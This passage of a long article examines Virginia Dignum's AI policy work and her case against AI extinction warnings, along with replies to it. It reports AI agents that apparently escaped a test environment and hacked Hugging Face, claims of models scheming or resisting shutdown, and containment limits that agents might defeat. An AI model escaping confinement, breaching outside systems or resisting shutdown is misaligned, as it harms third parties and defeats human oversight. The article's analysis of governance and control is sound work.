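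The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance ended in Geneva on 7 July. Participants called for a shift from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). In September, the Center on International Cooperation, a New York research centre, described governments and companies as still divided over the risks, the safeguards and who should set them in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). By November, new co-chairs were preparing the second Dialogue, according to the centre's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

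The UN therefore has both bodies that Dignum's committee recommended. Both have started work, but neither can compel governments or companies to act. In July 2026, Dignum told the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, that the most urgent questions about who benefits from AI belong at the international level, but that international organisations were being left behind in the race to develop it.

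### Children and AI

UNICEF wanted guidance for governments and companies because national AI strategies contained little about children. Dignum wrote UNICEF's *Policy Guidance on AI for Children* with Melanie Penagos, Klara Pigmans and Steven Vosloo. ELLIIT, a Swedish research network, says she led the work. UNICEF published a draft in 2020 and a second version in November 2021, more than two years before the lab opened.

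The guidance has nine requirements. AI systems should support children's development and well-being, include children, treat them fairly, protect their data, keep them safe, and be transparent and accountable to them. Governments and companies should also learn about children's rights, prepare children for a future with AI, and create conditions in which others can meet the requirements. Much of this repeats the EU's list, but how a system can meet these requirements depends on the user's age. A written explanation that satisfies a benefits claimant may be useless to a nine-year-old, and a child can't give meaningful consent to a long privacy notice.

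UNICEF asked several organisations to try out the draft, including SomeBuddy, a company that helps children in Finland and Sweden who may have experienced online harassment. A child reports an incident, software analyses the text, and the child receives legal and psychological advice tailored to the case. A person stays involved throughout, which matters because software could easily confuse a joke between friends with a threat. The pilot shows that a developer could apply the guidance to a real product, but it did not measure whether the children were better off than with an ordinary helpline.

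In December 2025 UNICEF issued a third version of its guidance, which has ten requirements and gives more weight to regulation and oversight. It also covers generative AI, including chatbots that children use as companions. The guidance remains voluntary, so a company can endorse it without carrying out the expensive parts.

### "AI first" and the Digital Omnibus

The lab has been more openly critical in its own papers than Dignum's committees were. In October 2025 the Commission published its Apply AI Strategy, which urges companies and public bodies to adopt an "AI first" policy, meaning that they should consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make important decisions. The Commission's main reason was slow adoption. Only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and the Commission hoped wider use would raise productivity and growth. It planned to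 mobilise about €1 billion, according to *Apply AI* (2025) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. A Council of the EU document also lists social aims, such as earlier diagnoses and more accessible public services.

Dignum and four colleagues replied in *AI first to purpose first*, which the AI Policy Lab published in its AIPEX series. They argue that the strategy puts speed and competitiveness above democratic values and benefits to society. Their alternative resembles Dignum's "question zero", which is whether AI is the best option. The 13.5% figure shows how few businesses use AI, but not how many would gain from it. Some, such as a small bakery, may have considered AI and sensibly decided against it, so the figure supports the paper's case more than the Commission's.

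Still, the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Under the strategy, organisations should weigh AI's risks as well as its benefits, and the lab has no objection to AI that serves a good purpose. They differ over whether to start with AI or with the purpose, and this can change what a public service does. In the benefit office, an official who starts with AI will probably try to improve the ranking of applicants, while one who starts with the purpose of housing people is more likely to notice the 200 residents who never managed to apply.

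On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, with a separate proposal for the AI Act. Rachele Carli, Tatjana Titareva and Dignum responded with *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus' Impact on the EU AI Act*. They describe the Act as an effort to base innovation on fundamental rights and ask whether the changes simplify the law or weaken it.

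The Commission's best argument was about timing. The rules for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were late, and some countries had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission proposed to wait until the standards were ready, or until August 2028 at the latest. Businesses strongly supported a delay, and *AI omnibus* (2026), by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, described the need for one as widely acknowledged. Dignum's own glass-box method gives some support to the Commission's argument, because auditors need specific requirements to check, and the standards supply many of those for the AI Act.

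Other changes are harder to defend, such as the Commission's proposal to drop a registration duty. The Act required companies to enter a system in an EU database if they decided it was exempt from the high-risk rules because it did only narrow or procedural tasks. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) gives the Commission's estimate of the savings, €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, which implies about 1,485 companies. Without the entries, authorities and the public would find it harder to notice a company that had wrongly exempted itself, an effect the Commission did not estimate.

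The Commission also proposed to end companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI and to have governments encourage this instead. It expected the change to save companies €222.75 million a year. The Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, objected that governments could hardly offer useful training for free. The Commission predicted that the whole package would save businesses €5 billion by 2029, but it published no full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

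In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) suggested treating the removal of duplicate paperwork separately from changes to safeguards. This is better than asking whether the package as a whole simplifies or dilutes the law, because the package does both. They also warned that tying a start date to the readiness of standards could make planning harder if companies can't predict the date.

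Parliament adopted the Omnibus in June 2026, according to The Good Lobby, a campaign group, and the deadline for some high-risk systems moved from 2026 to a later year. This gave industry much of the delay it wanted. The Good Lobby argued that delay was not a solution and that the package might have complicated the rules further. The delay hurts people like the woman who is 412th on the housing-benefit list. Software that decides who gets public benefits is generally high-risk under the Act, so her town has longer before it must meet the Act's standards for data quality and human oversight.

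### Chatbots as therapists

In September 2025, after a US Senate hearing at which parents described chatbots' part in their children's self-harm and deaths, the lab turned to chatbots used for mental health support. In *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025) blame design more than users. Companies build chatbots that seem empathetic and are always available, so people come to trust and confide in them. Someone who starts by asking for help with homework may later ask about suicidal thoughts, although nobody designed or tested the system for that.

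The article proposes limits on the length and daily number of conversations, deletion of past chats, regular reminders that the chatbot is not a person or a therapist, blocks on dangerous topics, and a ban on simulated empathy. It acknowledges that users may get around these limits or move to unregulated services. It therefore calls for binding rules on what companies may build and sell, with oversight during development instead of lawsuits after harm.

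They are right that a company shouldn't leave a distressed teenager to work out what its product can safely do. But they give no evidence that the limits they propose would help, and some could do harm. A time limit might end a conversation in the middle of a crisis. A chatbot that deletes past chats has no record that a user who seems calm today described a suicide plan yesterday.

There is also some evidence that chatbots can treat people. Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). They assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to either four weeks with the chatbot or a waiting list. Those who used it improved more, and they reported a bond with it similar to the bond patients report with human therapists. The researchers monitored its messages for safety,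 and a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, so the trial provides little evidence about ordinary chatbots that nobody supervises. It is still a reason not to ban simulated empathy outright, because a ban might remove part of what helped. Regulators could reasonably require companies to test a chatbot before selling it as therapy, as they do with medical devices, and set stricter limits for general chatbots.

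### Other advisory roles

Biographies often list Dignum's other past and recent positions together. In 2018 she co-founded ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, with Catelijne Muller and Aimee van Wynsberghe, fellow members of the EU expert group. She also belonged to the responsible AI working group of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an alliance of governments. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the AI work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and it no longer exists as a separate body.

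As of 2025, biographies listed Dignum as a member of expert groups at the OECD and at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and as co-chair of an AI ethics initiative at the IEEE, an engineering association. She also helped lead the Technology Policy Council of the ACM, an association of computer scientists. One biography calls her the council's chair, and another, on the website Tech Policy Press, calls her its co-chair. These posts may have changed since. Her work for the EU expert group and the UN advisory body has ended, although some older biographies still describe her as a member.

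## Dignum's case against extinction warnings, and the replies

Dignum has set out her views on AI's future mainly in a book for general readers and in essays on her own blog, so they are her own views rather than the AI Policy Lab's. The book, *The AI Paradox*, came out on 17 February 2026. Its central claim is that the more AI does, the more it shows "the irreplaceable nature of human intelligence", as quoted in Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026). She says that machines can replace tasks, such as analysing some medical images, but thinks that no machine can combine social understanding, ethical judgement, creativity, responsibility and experience as people do.

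### *The AI Paradox* and the limits of AI

The book sets out eight paradoxes and has chapters on regulation, power and superintelligence. Dignum has discussed all three subjects in interviews. In an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻, *专访｜AI伦理学者*, 2026), she said that governments can regulate particular uses of AI without holding back the technology, just as a speed limit outside a school does not stop manufacturers from building faster cars. On power, she worries that a machine built to do everything would leave decisions to the organisation that built it, which has its own interests.

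Dignum told the Carnegie Council that if superintelligence means a system more intelligent than any one person, two people who work well together already qualify. She would rather use AI to help people cooperate than wait for a machine to solve their problems. This is a good argument for cooperation, but it does not address the main worry. People who fear superintelligence usually mean a system that outperforms whole organisations, including those meant to supervise it.

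Events in 2026 weakened Dignum's claims about what AI can do. In her undated lecture slides, *AI*, she describes language models as relying on correlations instead of causes and as unable to distinguish the possible from the impossible. In 2026 AI helped settle several famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems no fast method can beat the standard approximations even slightly, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. Such a proof distinguishes the possible from the impossible very precisely. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. It is now difficult to claim that only people are creative, at least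 in mathematics.

Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a program can check each step of a proof, whereas no program can check in the same way whether a housing policy will work. The proof checker also gives some support to another of Dignum's points. She compares AI to a toolbox and complains that companies keep building one ever larger screwdriver. A proof checker is a different kind of tool, which follows explicit rules and is easy to inspect. It can verify a language model's proofs, and the two work better together than either does alone.

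Dignum likes the joke that AI is whatever AI can't do yet, and she says that each time AI solves a problem, people notice other things it still can't do. That may be true, but it means no achievement could count against the paradox. She also writes that making a plane fly better will never make it lay eggs. The comparison works only if we know in advance which abilities are like flying and which are like laying eggs. Language models began as programs that predict text, and few people expected them to prove famous conjectures.

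Her claims about responsibility are much stronger, because they don't depend on what AI can do. Even if the software in the benefit office detected that its ranking was unfair to one district and explained the problem better than any caseworker could, the town council would still have to answer to the woman in 412th place. She can vote against the council or take it to court, but she can't do either to the software. Dignum's slides mix the two kinds of claim when they describe language models as "incapable of moral thinking". The phrase is doubtful as a statement about ability, since a model can produce a sound argument about fairness. But it would remain true of a far more capable system as a statement about who must answer for a decision.

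### Percentages without data

Dignum made her most direct attack on extinction warnings in *No, AI will not kill us all* (Thinking in Public, 2026), an essay published on her blog on 12 September 2026. In it, she compiled her answers to journalists from at least five countries who had asked her how likely an "AI armageddon" was. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that, at about that time, major AI developers were backing a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow the development of the most advanced models.

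Dignum says the probabilities of extinction quoted in the press are opinions. To estimate a probability properly, a forecaster needs a model of how the event would happen, a class of similar events to compare it with, and data to check the estimate against. Insurers have all three for house fires, but nobody has any of them for human extinction by AI. She adds that this is why the estimates range across the whole scale. Dutch researchers made a similar complaint in a letter to the magazine Vrij Nederland after technology commentator Alexander Klöpping discussed extinction on television. They thought he was relying on an Anthropic employee's figure of about 10%, and said nobody could find any reasoning behind it.

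There is good evidence that the numbers are unstable. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a tournament in which 169 people spent months estimating and debating such risks. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. The debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

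However, people still have to make decisions about events that have never happened, and a lack of data does not make a risk small. Suppose a safety rule would halve the risk of extinction but delay new medicines, causing 8,000 deaths. With eight billion people in the world, halving a risk *p* saves 4 billion × *p* lives on average, so the rule saves more lives than it loses if *p* is above 0.0002%. A government could support it without knowing whether the risk is closer to 0.38% or 3%. A government that rejects the rule is also making an estimate, though it may not state one.

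The arithmetic in this reply would also justify expensive precautions against almost any catastrophe somebody can imagine. People therefore still need a reason other than a percentage to take extinction from AI seriously, such as an argument about how AI systems behave.

Dignum's objection also applies to her own title, "No, AI will not kill us all", which is itself a forecast. She has no more data for it than others have for an estimate of 10%. Her argument supports the much less reassuring conclusion that nobody knows. She also relied on expert judgement in a 2020 study of the UN's development goals, written with Max Tegmark and others, although that team worked from published studies and gave no probabilities.

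### Agents without a will

Dignum considers headlines about AI "taking control" irresponsible because they suggest a will that does not exist and distract readers from the people responsible. She sees no evidence that AI has consciousness or intentions. She says that reports of models scheming or resisting being shut down come from artificial tests that prompt the behaviour, and that researchers are seeing a pattern in text.

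An agent can do harm without having a will, though. A chess program has no desire to win, but it will still take a careless player's queen. Dignum makes much the same point with King Midas, who set no limits when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. She says an agent without limits will follow its goal blindly. People who warn about AI have used the Midas story for years to explain their worries, so she agrees with them on this point.

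The evidence is also no longer limited to tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Dignum responds to such cases by arguing that agents do not escape, because hacking takes computing power, energy, money and access rights, all of which people grant.

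That is a good answer to who is to blame, but it doesn't fully explain what happened. OpenAI built the agents and ran the test, and it can't pass the responsibility to its software. But while OpenAI supplied the computers, Hugging Face never gave the agents permission to enter its systems, and a weaker model with the same access would probably have failed to break in. The break-in required both a capable system and inadequate limits, yet Dignum writes that the system's capability is not the cause of such disasters. The Dutch researchers asked whether the models had really escaped or OpenAI simply lacked good monitoring. OpenAI stopped the experiment once it found out, as they noted, but that was too late to protect Hugging Face.

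The incident also shows a weakness in the comparison with speed limits. A limit outside a school applies to cars on a public road, but OpenAI's agents caused damage while the company was still testing them. Rules for particular uses, including most of those in the EU's AI Act, apply when a company puts a system on the market or into service, so they may not cover a dangerous test.

Dignum reasons in a similar way about the disasters that people most often describe. She argues that AI could help start a nuclear war only if a state had connected automated systems to its warning or launch procedures and removed the human decision. She accepts that AI can make the knowledge behind biological weapons easier to obtain, and calls that risk real, but notes that anyone who wants such a weapon must still take physical steps that authorities can regulate and detect. She fears a state or company using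 AI to watch and coerce people, rather than machines enslaving them. In each case she finds a failure of governance. She is probably right, but that doesn't tell us how likely the failure is, and her own examples of present harm show that governance often fails.

Her treatment of the paperclip maximiser is less convincing. In this thought experiment, made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything else in the world to make more of them. Dignum calls this a design failure that researchers on software agents have understood and addressed for thirty years, and she points to workshops on agents and norms that Frank Dignum started in 1996. But those researchers mostly studied agents whose goals a programmer writes down, while companies now train agents whose goals nobody has written down in full. The Dignums themselves complained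 in 2025 that developers neglect the older work. Developers have not solved the problem in the systems people now use, even though researchers may have understood it long ago.

### Present harms and the front page

Dignum also argues that stories of armageddon draw attention away from existing harms. One of her examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used an automated risk system and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, many of them with a migration background. Families fell into debt, some lost their homes, and the state took some of their children into care. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

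Australia's Robodebt scheme caused such a disaster with arithmetic simple enough for a pocket calculator. The government spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. A student might earn nothing and claim benefits for the first half of the year, then stop claiming when she found a job that paid $2,000 a fortnight. Averaging her $26,000 income would make it look as if she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she correctly reported nothing, so the government would send her a bill. The government issued hundreds of thousands of unlawful debt notices, and a Royal Commission found that the scheme had caused serious harm, including deaths. Robodebt is strong evidence for Dignum's view that somebody must be accountable for automated decisions, but it doesn't show what more capable systems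 might do.

Walraven (2026) shared Dignum's worry about attention. *Doomerism does not dominate the AI debate by coincidence*, published in the Belgian magazine Apache, made a similar case and criticised the companies' leaders. Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published in Jacobin, replied to people on the left who dismiss alarm about AI as "criti-hype", criticism that helps technology companies by exaggerating the power of their products. Phillips argued that the dangers are real and that organised labour and state regulation should confront them together.

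The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested a related claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, some read about immediate harms such as bias, and others read about AI's benefits. All were then asked how much various risks worried them. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, people worried much more about immediate harms.

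These results are strong evidence against the idea that readers who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination. But Dignum's claim was about news coverage, and the results don't refute it. Readers can worry about both problems, but an editor who leads with extinction has to move another story down the page. Legislators' time and research funders' budgets are limited too. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, while Dignum is describing months of coverage. Testing her claim would require counting articles over several years to see whether reporting on harms like Robodebt fell as reporting on extinction rose. Her own cases offer little support. The Dutch scandal brought down a government before extinction warnings were common in the news, so the warnings can't have kept it off the front page.

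### Who gains from the warnings

Dignum also distrusts the forecasters. She writes that the percentages usually come from people with a professional or commercial stake in the answer. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that the product is powerful, which may appeal to investors. Strict safety rules could protect large companies from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply.

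Some prominent warnings do come from inside the companies. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, has spoken of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months, but Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, identifies him as a member of OpenAI's board. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is a better counterexample. He left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers. He was still speaking out in November 2026, when he planned to warn European leaders about superintelligence, according to Sanganee (2026), in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*. The superforecasters in Karger's tournament mostly had no stake in AI companies either. Their median risk estimate was above zero but far below the experts', which gives Dignum's suspicion some support.

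Commercial interests can also favour optimism. In August 2026 Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word letter promising everyone a "personal superintelligence". Dignum told The Paper that the letter was self-serving marketing and that Zuckerberg's resistance to regulation suited Meta's business. The article also described a wider shift from doom to optimism among AI companies as they prepared to sell shares to the public. If some companies profit from alarm and others from reassurance, a reader can't tell who is right by asking who profits, though a stake is still a good reason to check a person's argument.

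### Pace, direction and inevitability

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the number of signatories the next day, and two days later Dignum put it above 1,300.

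Dignum answered with an essay, "Pacing is not direction", which she published in *Thinking in Public* on 31 July. The title distinguishes the speed of AI development from its direction. Ten days earlier, in her interview with the Carnegie Council, she had asked why people are in such a hurry, what they want the extra efficiency for, and who benefits from it. The tools that the employees want would not settle these questions. The same few companies could take ten years instead of three to build the same product, and the public might have no more say in what it was for.

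In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the statement, arguing that control over the pace is part of the ability to steer. He argued that governments and companies must prepare for this early, or they may be unable to coordinate when they need to. Dignum's distinction is sound, but it gives no reason to oppose the statement, because people need time to choose a direction.

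Dignum told the Carnegie Council that people make AI and can choose to make it differently or not at all, but they talk about it as if it were the weather and decide only whether to take an umbrella. In her view, the belief that AI is inevitable helps the small group who make the decisions, because people don't try to change what they think they can't. She recalled a documentary clip in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had told investors that the company would build a powerful AI and then ask it how to earn them a return. She called the investments a pyramid scheme and pointed out that money spent on AI, including public money and pension savings, can't be spent on anything else. In her *Responsible AI* slides for a 2026 talk, she also says that the current approach isn't the best one technically. Language models produced mathematical proofs that year, which makes this claim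 harder to believe.

Dignum is right that AI, unlike the weather, is a human choice, but competition can make that choice very hard to exercise. Suppose two companies would both prefer to spend an extra year on safety. If either takes the year alone, it loses its customers to the other, so both freely choose to hurry and neither gets what it wanted. Telling them that AI is a choice will not help unless they can make the choice together. The signatories asked for tools that would let companies do so, and in this respect their statement also argues against treating AI's course as inevitable.

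### Limits that both sides accept

The two sides agree more about agents than about extinction. Dignum calls releasing agents with broad permissions and no oversight a failure of governance, and few of the people she criticises would object. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, is not mainly concerned with existential risk, but he warned that capable systems might hack or obtain passwords in ways their developers had not expected. He considers both technical safeguards and regulation necessary, according to Shao (2026), in *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*.

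Such limits can work. Dignum's example of a legitimate task that runs out of control is the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9% before they largely recovered, all within an hour. Regulators then introduced automatic pauses in trading when the price of a large company's shares moved too fast, which they could do without knowing the trading programs' goals.

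A company that tests an agent could cut it off from the internet, cap its spending, and record its actions on a machine the agent can't alter. An outside auditor could check these limits, much as in the glass box method, without deciding whether the agent has a will or whether the risk of extinction is 0.38% or 10%.

The disagreement is about how long limits like these will hold. An agent that is good at finding flaws in other software may also find them in the software that confines it, so the signatories want the option to slow down while the defences catch up. Dignum puts more weight on who will answer for the damage if a company goes ahead anyway. A rule could serve both purposes by barring companies from starting a high-risk test until an outside auditor has approved the limits and a named executive has accepted responsibility for them.
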